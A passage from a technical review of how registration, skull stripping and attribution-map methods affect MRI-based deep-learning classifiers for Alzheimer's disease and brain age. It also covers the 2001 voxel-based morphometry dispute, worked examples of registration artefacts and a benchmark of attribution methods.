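To compare the attribution maps, they warped every map to the template with nonlinear registration, averaged the maps for each model, and looked at the voxels that held the top half of the relevance. The average maps looked much alike within each row of the table but differed greatly between rows. With the skull in the image, the highest relevance was in the scalp and skull. With the skull removed, it was along the edge of the brain, where skull stripping creates a sharp border. With Graz+, it was deep in the brain, next to the ventricles. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut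 learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) later examined the border created by skull stripping specifically.

Graz+ works by making the attribution map part of what the network learns. During training, the program computes a deep Taylor map $R$ for each scan and compares it with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The network then has to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \sum_{v} R_v M_v.$$

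The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. The second rewards relevance inside the brain. Since the total relevance is fixed, relevance inside the brain mask can rise only if relevance outside it falls. If the total is 1, raising the share inside the brain from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers $L$ by 0.3, about as much as raising the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.67 to 0.90. Training therefore strongly favors moving relevance into the brain.

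The researchers also accepted only Graz+ models with at least 90 percent of the relevance inside the mask, so these maps are expected to avoid the skull. The position of the relevance within the brain is more informative, because the mask covers the whole brain and the reward is the same everywhere inside it. The reward may still favour deep tissue indirectly, because deep Taylor decomposition divides a unit's relevance among all the voxels that fed it, and near the surface of the brain some of those voxels lie outside the mask.

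The maps also became more concentrated. The highest-scoring tenth of voxels held about 20 percent of the relevance with the skull left in, 35 percent with it removed and 75 percent with Graz+. Tinauer and colleagues think accuracy improved because the network no longer learned from misleading voxels in the scalp or at the artificial edge.

Their last comparison suggests that much of the evidence was simple. They calculated the volumes of each person's whole brain, grey matter and ventricles, and gave them to a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier. It reached 82.0 percent, about the same as the best ordinary network. The researchers infer that their ordinary networks responded mostly to overall volume. If so, nonlinear registration should have removed some of the evidence, yet accuracy rose. As with brain age, better alignment may have made up for the loss, or the registration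 may have left enough of the volume differences for the network to use.

### Networks trained without any registration

In *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, Cho and Wallraven asked how well networks with the same design agree on which voxels are important. They used 1,452 scans from four public collections and set aside 146 for testing. Half of their experiments used nonlinearly registered scans and half used unregistered ones, all skull-stripped. Within each half, they trained networks with and without augmentation, which here meant randomly mirroring, rotating or bending the training scans. They repeated each of the four set-ups with 100 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the other random parts of training.

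Guided backpropagation maps of the 146 test scans were computed for each network, standardised and averaged. The voxels that ranked high in more than half of the networks were then counted. Networks trained on registered scans shared considerably more of these voxels than networks trained on unregistered scans, and augmentation increased the number further, though by less.

The highest-scoring regions also differed. With registration, they were mostly the ventricles, other fluid spaces and the parahippocampal region. Without it, they were mostly in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The brainstem ranked high in both cases.

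The problem with this comparison is that Cho and Wallraven describe how they registered scans for training, but don't mention aligning the maps of unregistered scans to the template before averaging them and looking up regions in the atlas. If they omitted that step, the averages for networks trained on unregistered scans are blurred, so small chance differences between networks determine which voxels rank highest, and agreement falls even if every network relies on the same structure. The region names would also be unreliable, because a high score in one structure could be assigned to whatever structure the atlas has at those coordinates. This might explain the occipital lobe's high rank.

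The networks also differed in accuracy. Cho and Wallraven compared them at fixed stages of training, each defined by a level of error, but the later levels differed between the two kinds of scan. At the last stage, the augmented networks had an average error of 5.35 years with registration and 6.07 years without. More accurate networks might agree more, regardless of registration. Comparing them at the same error would remove this difference. The first stages had identical thresholds, but they are of limited help because the networks' errors were still above 20 years, which means they could hardly estimate age at all.

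The effect on accuracy is better supported because it doesn't depend on the maps. Without augmentation, 53 of 100 networks trained on registered images reached an error of 6.0 years, whereas only 15 of 100 trained on unregistered images reached even 6.95. The researchers could find out how much of the disagreement between maps is real by applying the transformations they had already computed to the unregistered maps and counting the voxels again.

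### Why the experiments disagree

Registration seemed to matter little in *Investigating Image Registration Impact on Preterm Birth Classification* (2019), by Grigorescu, Cordero-Grande and colleagues. They trained a network to tell from newborns' brain scans whether a baby had been born early or at term, and computed LRP maps for each of several registration techniques. The maps showed "no visually striking differences" and highlighted anatomically plausible features in both groups. A companion paper, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Preterm Birth Classification* (2019), also reports plausible features from LRP maps of such scans.

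Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Ageing changes the size of the ventricles, which nonlinear registration is meant to equalise, so a brain-age network should be sensitive to the choice of registration. If the signs of preterm birth lie more in the brightness of the tissue, which every type of registration largely preserves, the choice would matter less. But the tasks can't explain all of the disagreement, because Alzheimer's disease also enlarges the ventricles and shrinks the brain, yet Tinauer and colleagues' maps hardly changed. In two of their three treatments, high scores in the scalp or at the brain's edge may have masked any changes deeper inside.

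The way researchers compare maps matters too. Tinauer and colleagues and Grigorescu and colleagues judged similarity by eye, but two maps can look alike and still differ voxel by voxel, as Jelitzki and colleagues found with their two schizophrenia networks. Dinsdale and colleagues' finding is about how widely the scores spread, which is easier to see, but a number would still help. Tinauer and colleagues calculated the share of relevance in the top tenth of voxels for the three treatments of the skull, and this measure would work equally well for two types of registration.

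The effect of registration on the maps may depend on the attribution method. The two experiments with clear differences between maps, by Dinsdale and colleagues and by Cho and Wallraven, used gradient-based methods, and the first also used attention gates. The two experiments without visible differences used LRP or deep Taylor decomposition. So did Hofmann and colleagues, whose brain-age ensembles for registered and unregistered scans had similar maps. The two kinds of method can disagree about the same network, as they did for Böhle and colleagues, so registration could affect one and not the other. With so few experiments, the pattern may be a coincidence. Computing both kinds of map for the same networks would show whether it is.

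None of these map comparisons measures the effect of registration against the ordinary variation between networks. Levakov and colleagues' networks, which shared one design, had a mean Dice overlap of only 0.17. If two such networks trained with different registrations overlapped by 0.16, the registration would have made almost no difference, whereas an overlap of 0.08 would suggest a real effect. Cho and Wallraven trained enough networks for such a test, but the result would be hard to interpret without maps in a common space.

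For brain age, registration appears to change which people's ages a network mispredicts, and probably how widely the regions the network relies on are spread over the brain. The evidence that registration changes which region matters most is much weaker. For Alzheimer's disease, the treatment of the skull has so far had a larger effect than registration.

### When registration fails or the pipeline changes

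A network that learns from registered scans also comes to depend on the registration program. In *Brain Age Prediction*, Rajabli, Soltaninejad and colleagues (2024) reviewed deep-learning studies of brain age and found that researchers rarely test how small registration errors affect the estimate. When Rajabli and colleagues inspected their own scans after affine registration and the other preparatory steps, about 4 percent failed, mostly because of a damaged brain mask or a failed registration.

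Even a successful registration can increase a network's error if it differs from the one used in training. Rajabli and colleagues describe a test of four networks by Dular and colleagues. On scans from an unfamiliar site, prepared in the usual way, the mean error was up to 3.65 years. On scans processed with a different pipeline, it ranged from 3.71 to 9.80 years, depending on the network and on how the researchers corrected for a constant offset. A pipeline includes more than registration, so registration may not account for all of the increase.

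In a comparison of four preprocessing pipelines across four brain-age networks, affine registration gave significantly lower errors than rigid registration, while correcting the brightness of the scans made no significant difference. For a given network and set of scans, the choice of pipeline could raise the mean error by up to 0.75 years. Networks that used whole scans at full resolution were the least sensitive to this choice. More thorough preprocessing helped most on new collections of scans, contrary to the common view that networks trained on nearly raw scans transfer better.

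Dartora and colleagues chose rigid registration because it is simple and quick for other researchers to repeat. Leaving it out made the age estimates worse, even though they had varied the training scans heavily. Their results also show that the effect of skull stripping depends on the task. Their network had a mean error of 2.67 years on whole heads and 3.08 years on stripped brains, whereas stripping made Tinauer and colleagues' ordinary Alzheimer's classifiers more accurate. Something outside the brain may help to estimate age, or the stripping may have removed or damaged useful tissue.

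Randomly altering the training scans, known as augmentation, can make a network less dependent on exact registration. Rajabli and colleagues applied small affine transformations, blur, noise and other changes to scans they had already registered. In the published version, *Brain Age Prediction* (2025), better preparation and training together reduced the error from 5.25 to 2.79 years on one outside collection and from 4.35 to 3.75 on another. The estimates also became more robust to registration errors. Augmentation can also change the attribution maps. In Cho and Wallraven's experiment, the cerebellum, brainstem and thalamus ranked much higher for networks trained on registered scans with augmentation than for networks in the other set-ups. Two studies with the same registration may therefore get different maps if only one of them uses augmentation.

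## Can registration create the pattern that the map shows?

Brain researchers were already debating this question in 2001, years before attribution maps were used in their field. They disagreed about voxel-based morphometry (VBM), which registers the scans of two groups to a template, tests at every voxel whether the groups differ, and maps the significant differences. Like a group attribution map, a VBM map means little unless each voxel shows the same structure in everyone.

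### How voxel-based morphometry works

The older way to compare brains was to outline a structure on every scan and measure it. *Voxel-Based Morphometry* (Kurth, Luders and Gaser, 2015) explains that this method requires a structure with clear boundaries and can miss a change that affects only part of the outlined region. Voxel-based morphometry (VBM) covers the whole brain and needs no outlines. John Ashburner and Karl Friston described the original procedure in *Voxel-based morphometry* (2000). Software registers every scan to the same space, picks out the grey matter, and smooths the resulting images. It then compares two groups of scans at each voxel and corrects for the number of tests.

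Registration changes what such a test can find. Suppose a structure holds 800 mm³ of grey matter in a patient and 1,000 mm³ in the template. After a perfect nonlinear registration, it fills 1,000 mm³ in the patient's image too, so the loss is no longer visible. "Modulation" restores the difference by multiplying each grey-matter value by the Jacobian determinant, here 0.8. Ashburner (2002), in *SPM99 Gem 15*, a reply to a question on the SPM mailing list, describes a modulated image as a map of voxel compression multiplied by tissue probabilities. Modulation changes the test from comparing the concentration of grey matter at each position to comparing the amount.

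Modulation is now routine. For example, *Intrinsic brain functional connectivity predicts treatment-related motor complications*, a study of Parkinson's disease, scaled the registered grey matter by the determinants and then smoothed it with a filter 8 mm wide.

### The dispute of 2001

Fred Bookstein titled an article "'Voxel-Based Morphometry' Should Not Be Used with Imperfectly Registered Images". A voxel test compares values at fixed coordinates, so it can't distinguish a group with less tissue from a group whose tissue lies slightly to one side. *A Critical Analysis of Voxel Based Morphometry (VBM)* (Thacker, 2003) quotes Bookstein's conclusion that the significant pattern will be "a function of misregistration as much as true geometric variation".

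A simple model shows how this happens. Let $f(x)$ be the smoothed grey-matter value along a line through the template, and let $\delta_i$ be the misalignment that remains in person $i$. The value at $x$ is then roughly

$$f(x) + f'(x)\,\delta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ stands for all other variation. If the average misalignment differs by $\Delta$ between patients and healthy people, the group averages differ by $f'(x)\Delta$, even though everyone has the same amount of tissue. The false difference is largest at edges, where $f$ is steep. If grey matter rises from 0 to 1 over 4 mm, a shift of half a millimetre produces a difference of 0.125.

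Ashburner and Friston replied in *Why voxel-based morphometry should be used*, in the same issue of *NeuroImage*. They argued that Bookstein had misunderstood the aim of VBM, which is to discount large differences in position and shape and detect the smaller ones that registration leaves behind. If registration were perfect, everyone's unmodulated grey-matter map would match the template, and the differences would all be in the deformation field. Researchers can test that field directly with tensor-based morphometry.

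On the central point Ashburner and Friston agreed with Bookstein: VBM findings can reflect systematic registration errors. They rejected his argument about voxel tests on smooth data, however, which they said holds only without error variance. The model shows why error variance matters. With $n$ people in each group, a spread $s$ in the misalignments and a spread $\sigma$ in everything else, the test statistic is about

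$$t(x) = \frac{f'(x)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\left(f'(x)^2 s^2 + \sigma^2\right)}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is zero, the slope cancels out of $t$ except for its sign. A tiny slope far from any edge then gives as large a $t$ as the edge does, and smoothing gives almost every voxel some slope. With $\Delta = 0.5$ mm, $s = 1$ mm and $n = 50$, the magnitude of $t$ is 2.5 wherever there is any slope. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 2.3 at the edge in the example but only 0.25 where the slope is 0.01 per millimetre.

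So Ashburner and Friston were right that real noise keeps the false difference from spreading, but the noise doesn't remove the difference at the edge. With 200 people in each group, $t$ at the edge rises to 4.6, so the same artefact would be more statistically significant in a larger study.

Thacker, who advises against using VBM at all, adds that a program can determine the alignment only at edges. Following Bookstein's advice to disregard results near edges therefore discards the best-aligned parts of the image. Thacker also objects that the original method would find nothing if registration were accurate, which is true of unmodulated VBM but not of modulated VBM.

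Later work confirmed Bookstein's premise. *Registration accuracy for VBM studies varies according to region* compared the positions of landmarks in healthy people and in patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or semantic dementia. With every method tested, including SPM5 and DARTEL, misregistration varied across the brain in a way that depended on the disease. In the model, $\Delta$ is therefore probably not zero when patients have dementia.

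Modulation solves only part of the problem, because it preserves the total amount of tissue but a wrong deformation field still assigns some of it to the wrong place. As late as 2014, Radua, Canales-Rodríguez and colleagues wrote in *Validity of modulation and optimal settings for advanced voxel-based morphometry* that modulation lacked experimental validation. Researchers kept using it, and they still have to judge whether each peak shows a loss of tissue or a shift in the tissue's position.

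### From a voxel test to a classifier

A neural network is more exposed to registration artefacts than a voxel-wise test because it can combine faint traces from thousands of voxels. The deformation depends on a person's anatomy, which depends partly on the diagnosis, so any change the deformation makes to the image can help predict the label.

The most direct effect of nonlinear registration is to move differences in shape from the image into the deformation field. *Unlocking Neural Transparency* tested how much diagnostic information the field holds by training one network on Jacobian maps and another on registered scans, with four classes from healthy to moderate or severe dementia. The network trained on Jacobian maps did better in every class, with 95.2 against 88.3 percent for healthy people and 90.2 against 83.4 percent for the most severe cases. The researchers balanced the classes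 by adding synthetic examples interpolated from real ones. If any of these got into the test data, both sets of figures are too high, but the comparison probably still holds.

An attribution map of a registered scan can be dark over a structure that has shrunk badly, because registration has restored the structure to its normal size. The preprocessing misleads a reader who takes the dark area for healthy tissue, or for tissue that doesn't matter to the diagnosis.

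### Enlarged ventricles at template size

Registration can also add something to the image. For example, a line from the middle of the brain to the skull might be 60 mm long. In the template, the first 10 mm are ventricle and the other 50 mm are tissue. One healthy person matches the template exactly, while a patient has 20 mm of ventricle and 40 mm of tissue.

A perfect registration finds the point in the patient's scan that matches each template position $x$:

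$$\varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{for } x \le 10 \\ 20 + 0.8\,(x-10) & \text{for } x > 10 \end{cases}$$

Registration squeezes the fluid to half its width and stretches the tissue by a quarter. Both people's ventricles now end at 10 mm, so their width no longer gives any information about the diagnosis.

But no scanner records a perfectly sharp edge. Suppose that brightness rises evenly from 0 in the fluid to 100 in the tissue over 2 mm in both original scans. The healthy person's edge runs from 9 to 11 mm, so the brightness at 9.5 mm is 25. The patient's edge starts at 19 mm, which registration moves to 9.5 mm, so the brightness there is 0. The squeezing has sharpened the fluid side of the edge. The tissue side is blurrier than the healthy person's, with a brightness of 90 at 11 mm instead of 100.

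A classifier only has to check whether the brightness at 9.5 mm is above 12.5. Noise would make one voxel unreliable, but the ventricle walls pass through thousands. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 in each voxel and is independent between voxels, the average over 100 voxels has a standard deviation of 2, which is small compared with the brightness difference of 25. The classifier can also use the stretching of the tissue, since a texture that repeated every 4 mm now repeats every 5 mm.

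This classifier's attribution map would be bright along the ventricle walls. A doctor might conclude that the network had detected enlarged ventricles, or disease in the tissue beside them, when it had actually measured the sharpness of an edge. Dinsdale and colleagues found that attention narrowed to the ventricles after nonlinear registration. This is what one would expect from such traces, but it doesn't prove that this particular trace was responsible.

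In this example the disease causes the trace, so the classifier would be right about new patients whose scans went through the same steps, but it would fail if the steps changed. On a sharper scanner, with an edge 1 mm wide, the healthy person's brightness at 9.5 mm would also be 0, and the classifier would label this person a patient.

Real programs avoid the sudden change in $\varphi$ at 10 mm because the regulariser penalises it. They may leave the patient's ventricle slightly too wide, say 11 mm, which is the systematic error Bookstein had in mind.

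The choice of template determines whose images are deformed most. *Bayesian Tensor-on-Tensor Varying Coefficient Model for Forecasting Alzheimer's Disease Progression* (2026) registered its scans to a template made from 52 cognitively normal people. Images of patients with shrunken brains usually need larger deformations to fit such a template, so they should carry stronger traces of the deformation.

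A mismatched template can also bias measurements. *Automated Spatial Brain Normalization and Hindbrain White Matter Reference Tissue* measured how much of a radioactive tracer the brains of Alzheimer's model mice took up. When the researchers registered scans from the last disease stage to a template from an earlier stage, they underestimated uptake by up to 2.9 percent on average. With a template from the same stage, the mean error was 0.2 percent. Even then, measurements of individual animals were biased towards the template's values, so uptake that was 10 percent above the template's was measured about 1.4 percent too low.

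### The edge that skull stripping leaves

Skull stripping leaves a hard outline where the software detects the brain's surface, and that surface changes as the brain shrinks. In the Graz group's nine-model study, relevance was concentrated along this outline. The group has since investigated how much its Alzheimer's classifiers depend on the outline and how much on texture, the shades of grey within the tissue.

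Tinauer, Ropele and Langkammer reported the first result on texture in a conference abstract. In each scan, they set every voxel above a brightness threshold to white and the rest to black. A network could still separate 404 images of Alzheimer's patients from 905 of healthy people, so they concluded that texture was negligible.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (December 2025) reports the full version of this experiment. The group took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. They registered every scan nonlinearly to MNI152 and made eight versions of it, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or in black and white at one of three thresholds. They trained a small network 30 times on each version, using ten data splits and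 three sets of starting weights. The thresholds in the table are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter, and the other figures are mean accuracies in percent.

| Image | Whole head | Skull stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5 | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25 | 78.0 | 81.6 |

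Removing every shade of grey from the skull-stripped images lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the network evidently didn't need texture. It is harder to show that the network didn't use texture when it was available, but the LRP maps suggest this. The average map for skull-stripped grey images correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with the maps for skull-stripped black-and-white images, and at only 0.13 with the map for whole heads in grey. Relevance lay mostly along the contours of the brain.

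An exact nonlinear registration would make the black-and-white images nearly identical for everybody, so a network could only guess. An accuracy of about 80 percent means that a good deal of each person's shape survives the registration, or that the registration and the stripping leave traces that the network can use instead.

The researchers describe performance as stable across the eight versions, since only 120 of 600 statistical comparisons were significant after correction. That seems too generous, because the averages range from 62.5 to 81.6 percent and a 15 percent test set contains only about 54 people, too few to detect moderate differences reliably. The bottom row also fits poorly with the idea that the gain depends on an artificial outline, since whole heads reached 78.0 percent at the highest threshold without any stripping. The threshold itself may have made the boundary between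 brain and fluid easier to find.

The outline may not be a shortcut, because brains do shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and a network that measures the shrinkage from the outline is using a real sign of the disease. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain with stripping, from 78.2 to 82.0 percent on MRI scans, and attributes it to the removal of irrelevant features and noise. Accuracy on one collection of scans isn't enough to decide between these readings.

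Scans from other hospitals would be more informative. If the advantage of stripping comes from something peculiar to one collection or its processing, most of it should disappear on scans collected and prepared elsewhere, but it should remain if stripping helps by making brain shrinkage easier to measure.

Texture may matter more in other kinds of scan. The Graz group also works with R2\* maps, which show how quickly the MRI signal decays in each voxel. In grey matter the decay rate closely follows the iron content, and Alzheimer's patients often have more iron in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, a 2024 study of 117 patients and 219 healthy people, found that its network relied mainly on this area, which is consistent with findings from brain tissue.

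The follow-up shows that this depends on preparation. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on unregistered R2\* maps. Accuracy was 64.2 percent with the whole head, 77.0 percent after skull stripping, and 75.9 percent with the whole head and Graz+ training, which rewards relevance inside the brain. They then clustered the LRP maps by similarity, once in native space and once after warping them to MNI152.

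The stripped and Graz+ networks were about equally accurate, but their maps looked different. In native space, the stripped network's maps fell into groups that reflected brain volume and mask position. Warping merged those groups, so a researcher who looked only at the aligned maps would have missed a sign that the network depended on position and size.

The Graz+ network's maps separated into patients and healthy people only after they were warped to template space, with relevance in the basal ganglia. The researchers see this as a sign of more biologically meaningful features. But the warp differs between patients and healthy people, so it could have contributed to the separation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the other two networks' maps went through the same kind of warp and didn't separate this way.

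### When a lesion misleads the registration

Registration assumes that everything in the scan has a counterpart in the template, but a stroke lesion has none. If the dead tissue is as dark as fluid, the program can improve the match by shrinking the lesion and pulling healthy tissue over it, or by dragging the lesion towards the nearest ventricle. Segmentation software has a similar problem because it assigns every voxel to one of the tissues in its model, which has no category for stroke lesions.

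*Spatial normalization for voxel-based lesion symptom mapping* examined registration in 122 stroke patients. In five, the brain's midline was already displaced to one side. All three nonlinear methods left the displacement in place and made it worse in three of the five. They also displaced midlines that had been straight in the original scan and after affine registration. An atlas may then assign tissue near the midline to the wrong hemisphere, and an attribution map in the same space will have the same error.

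The usual remedy is to mask the lesion. Somebody outlines it on the scan, and the program ignores the outlined voxels when it measures the mismatch:

$$D_w = \sum_x w(T(x))\,\big(F(x) - M(T(x))\big)^2$$

As before, $F$ is the template, $M$ the scan and $T$ the transformation. The weight $w$ is 0 inside the lesion and 1 elsewhere. Inside the lesion, only the regulariser affects $T$, so the program continues the deformation of the surrounding tissue smoothly across it. Shrinking the lesion therefore no longer improves the measured match. The weighting can't recover the true position of tissue that no longer exists, and the larger the lesion, the less certain the estimated deformation inside it. If swelling has pushed healthy tissue aside, the registration still has to move that tissue back.

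Masking a lesion excludes it only from the registration, so the lesion is still in the image that a classifier receives. Masking can also introduce a new difference between the groups, because healthy people have no lesions to mask. Researchers can avoid this by copying each patient's mask onto a healthy person's scan and registering both scans in the same way.

### Checks a researcher can run

Training the same network on only the Jacobian determinants of the same people's deformation fields shows how much the deformation reveals about the label. If the network does no better than chance, traces of local stretching are an unlikely explanation for the map. High accuracy shows only that the deformation contains information about the label, which the network trained on registered scans may not be using.

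A simulation can test whether registration creates the pattern. A researcher can enlarge the ventricles in healthy people's scans by computer and register the altered scans to the template. If the network then tends to label these people as patients, it is responding to the enlargement or to how registration changed it, since they have no disease. Thacker reports that a colleague, Bill Crum, proposed a similar test for VBM. *Comparison of Two Methods for Automatic Brain Morphometry Analysis* describes one that Schwarz and Kašpárek ran with simulated volume changes in 20 images.

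A researcher can check whether a classifier depends on the registration program by training it on scans aligned with one program and testing it on scans aligned with another. A sharp fall in accuracy, or a shift in the map's peak, suggests that it does. A stable result is less conclusive, because all accurate programs squeeze large ventricles and may leave similar traces. *Neonatal Neurobehavior and Diffusion MRI Changes in Brain Reorganization*, a study of newborn rabbits, repeated its voxel analysis for a related reason, since the choice of reference brain could have biased the result.

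**A researcher can test whether registration error predicts the label.** This requires measuring the error for each scan, preferably from landmarks. If a simple classifier can tell patients from healthy people by these errors alone, the network might do so too. The researcher can then check whether the network remains as accurate when it compares patients and healthy people with similar errors. Overlap scores are often too coarse for this. *AdaptAD* (2026), which combines skull stripping with nonlinear registration, checked 1,004 scans automatically and by eye. Six people whom it later excluded for other reasons had scores between 0.989 and 0.993, within the range of the people it kept. Scores this close together make it hard to detect errors of a few millimetres.

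**The template can be built without the test data.** VBM studies commonly make a template from all their participants, as *Associations Between Cortical Iron Accumulation and Memory* did with healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment. This is reasonable for comparing two groups, but for a classifier it means that the test scans influence how the training scans look. The effect may be small, since each person contributes only a hundredth of a template made from 100 people, but it is easy to avoid by building the template from the training scans alone. Cross-validation then requires a new template for each split of the data.

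Similar care helps with skull stripping. *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* trained a network to detect scans that had been mirrored by mistake. The researchers made the mirrored copies before stripping the skulls, so that any asymmetry in the stripping software would affect both classes alike. They also tested the network on scans from two stripping programs, including one not used in training. An Alzheimer's classifier that relied on the brain outline left by one program would probably do worse on scans stripped by the other.

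## Is an aligned attribution map a correct one?

Registration puts attribution maps in the same coordinates, but it can't correct a wrong score. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) show that aligned maps of the same network can contradict each other. They trained a network to estimate age from registered MRI scans, computed maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched healthy people, and tested every voxel for a difference between the groups. In the LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, the area around the lateral ventricles contributed more to estimated age in patients than in healthy people. In the maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each voxel's gradient by its brightness, the same area contributed less in patients. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network with different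 starting weights.

Siegel and colleagues argue that both results can't be true, but they could be if one measures a gradient and the other a contribution. For example, 20 ml of fluid in the ventricles might add 5 years to the estimate and 40 ml might add 8 years, with the curve almost flat at 40 ml. A patient with 40 ml would then have a larger contribution but a smaller gradient than a patient with 20 ml. However, DeepLIFT also measures contributions, and it agreed with SmoothGrad, so a flattening curve is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

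### Prediction tasks with a known answer

To find out which maps are wrong, researchers need to know what the network relied on. To establish this without altering any images, Siegel and colleagues chose prediction targets whose source in the brain they knew. They used about 45,000 UK Biobank scans and worked in four stages of increasing realism.

The first stage uses measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain. A network could estimate the raw volume from the size of the whole head, so the researchers collected many measurements of other regions, summarised them as principal components (the main ways in which they vary together), and subtracted what these components predicted about the caudate. They chose the number of components to remove by eye, from 15 for the brainstem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base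 of the frontal lobe. As a check, they trained new networks on scans with the target region blanked out. The share of variation these networks explained fell from 88 to 3 percent for the caudate and to almost nothing for most other targets, though 31 percent remained for the brainstem.

In the second stage, two such measurements define each artificial disease. For example, a person is a "patient" if the gyrus rectus is large and the caudate is small. The networks labelled 83 and 80 percent of people correctly for the two diseases, a modest gain over the roughly 75 percent that calling everyone healthy would have scored.

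The third stage uses real damage. The network estimates the total volume of a person's white matter lesions, and the correct map is an outline of those lesions. In the fourth, the network estimates brain age. Nobody knows the correct map for this task, so the researchers only checked how many of the 17 highest-scoring regions were among 17 that a large earlier study had linked to ageing. Like the comparison of Alzheimer's maps with a meta-analysis, this tests whether a map is plausible.

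All scans were linearly registered to MNI152 space. To account for the remaining differences in shape when scoring the maps, the researchers used the inverse of each person's nonlinear deformation field to fit the atlas regions to that person's brain. Poor alignment between people is therefore unlikely to explain the errors they found.

### How the three methods scored

Siegel and colleagues used three measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that lies inside the correct region, including a margin of 2 mm for the single-region targets. The true positive rate is the percentage of cases in which the correct region was among the three highest-scoring regions. The false positive rate is the percentage of cases in which some scores more than 2 cm from the correct region exceed the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it.

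The table gives the two rates in percent for eight targets. The LRP column shows the lowest and highest results from four common sets of propagation rules, and the Grad-CAM column shows results for the last convolutional layer.

| Target | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45 | 1 | 71 | 99 |
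| Putamen, brightness | 26–48 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72 | 0 | 6 | 99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99 | 4 | 0 | 99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86 | 22 | 14 | 100 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35 | 5 | 68 | 99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22 | 2 | 61 | 99 |

The false positive rate, averaged over the eight targets, was between 36 and 56 percent for the four LRP variants and 4 percent for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM found the correct region in 38 percent of cases. Taking its feature maps from an earlier layer, which gives a finer grid, raised this figure from 6 to 65 percent for the hippocampus but lowered it from 84 to 8 percent for the caudate, so a coarse grid can't be the only problem.

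SmoothGrad also had a significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than LRP or Grad-CAM across the tasks. The pattern was similar for a second type of network, DenseNet-121.

The ranking reversed when Siegel and colleagues applied the same methods to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated the outline of the labelled object as the correct region. LRP and Grad-CAM now did well, and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers infer that Grad-CAM and LRP's usual rules suit photographs, which have large objects and sharp edges, but fail on the faint, gradual differences in brain scans.

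That is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than the images. The photograph task was classification, while most of the brain tasks required predicting a number. The researchers discarded negative scores for photographs and took absolute values for brains. An object's outline is also a less certain reference than a corrected brain measurement, because a network may recognise a husky partly by the snow, and a method that correctly highlighted the snow would then score lower.

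The results don't count against LRP as a whole, because Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to LRP with its most basic rule throughout the network, did well. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the problem is the refined rules, which reduce or discard negative contributions and seem to draw relevance towards sharp boundaries such as the walls of the ventricles. They discussed the implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's developers, and call for rules adapted to brain scans. Kerstin Ritter, one of the senior researchers, also worked on the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, which used LRP rules from the same family.

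Maps from such rules now need support from another method, especially when they peak at a high-contrast boundary. SmoothGrad maps by Levakov and colleagues and by Dartora and colleagues provide some support for the ventricles' importance in brain-age prediction. The LRP maps that looked alike with and without registration are harder to trust, because a method that highlights the same boundaries in every network could have produced that similarity.

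### A pixel that only cancels noise

Even an accurate map can give high scores to pixels that contain no sign of the disease. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem for linear models. An example with two pixels is enough to show it.

Suppose that pixel 1 lies in the hippocampus and pixel 2 in healthy tissue nearby. The hippocampus contributes a signal $s$, which is 3 in healthy people and 1 in patients. The scanner adds an amount $d$ to both pixels, 5 on some days and 2 on others:

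$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Pixel 1 alone is unreliable, because a patient scanned on a bright day has $x_1 = 6$ and a healthy person scanned on a dark day has $x_1 = 5$, which makes the patient look healthier. Pixel 2 does not distinguish the groups by itself, since it is 5 or 2 in both. But $x_1 - x_2$ is always 3 for healthy people and 1 for patients. The best linear classifier therefore has weights of 1 and −1, and its gradient map gives the two pixels equal importance. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable.

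A reader who took the map as a picture of the disease would conclude that the disease also affects the tissue at pixel 2. The map still accurately describes the classifier, which would make mistakes without that pixel.

Perfect registration doesn't help in this example, because both pixels already show the same tissue in everybody. The second pixel gets its weight because it shares the scanner's brightness with the first, and registration doesn't remove that brightness. Alignment may even make the cancelling easier for a linear classifier to learn, because the classifier can use pixel 2 as a reference only if the tissue it shows always appears at the same coordinates.

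How large the misleading weight becomes depends on how cleanly pixel 2 records the disturbance. If it also has independent noise $e$, so that $x_2 = d + e$, the best weights are in the proportion

$$1 : -\frac{\operatorname{var}(d)}{\operatorname{var}(d) + \operatorname{var}(e)}.$$

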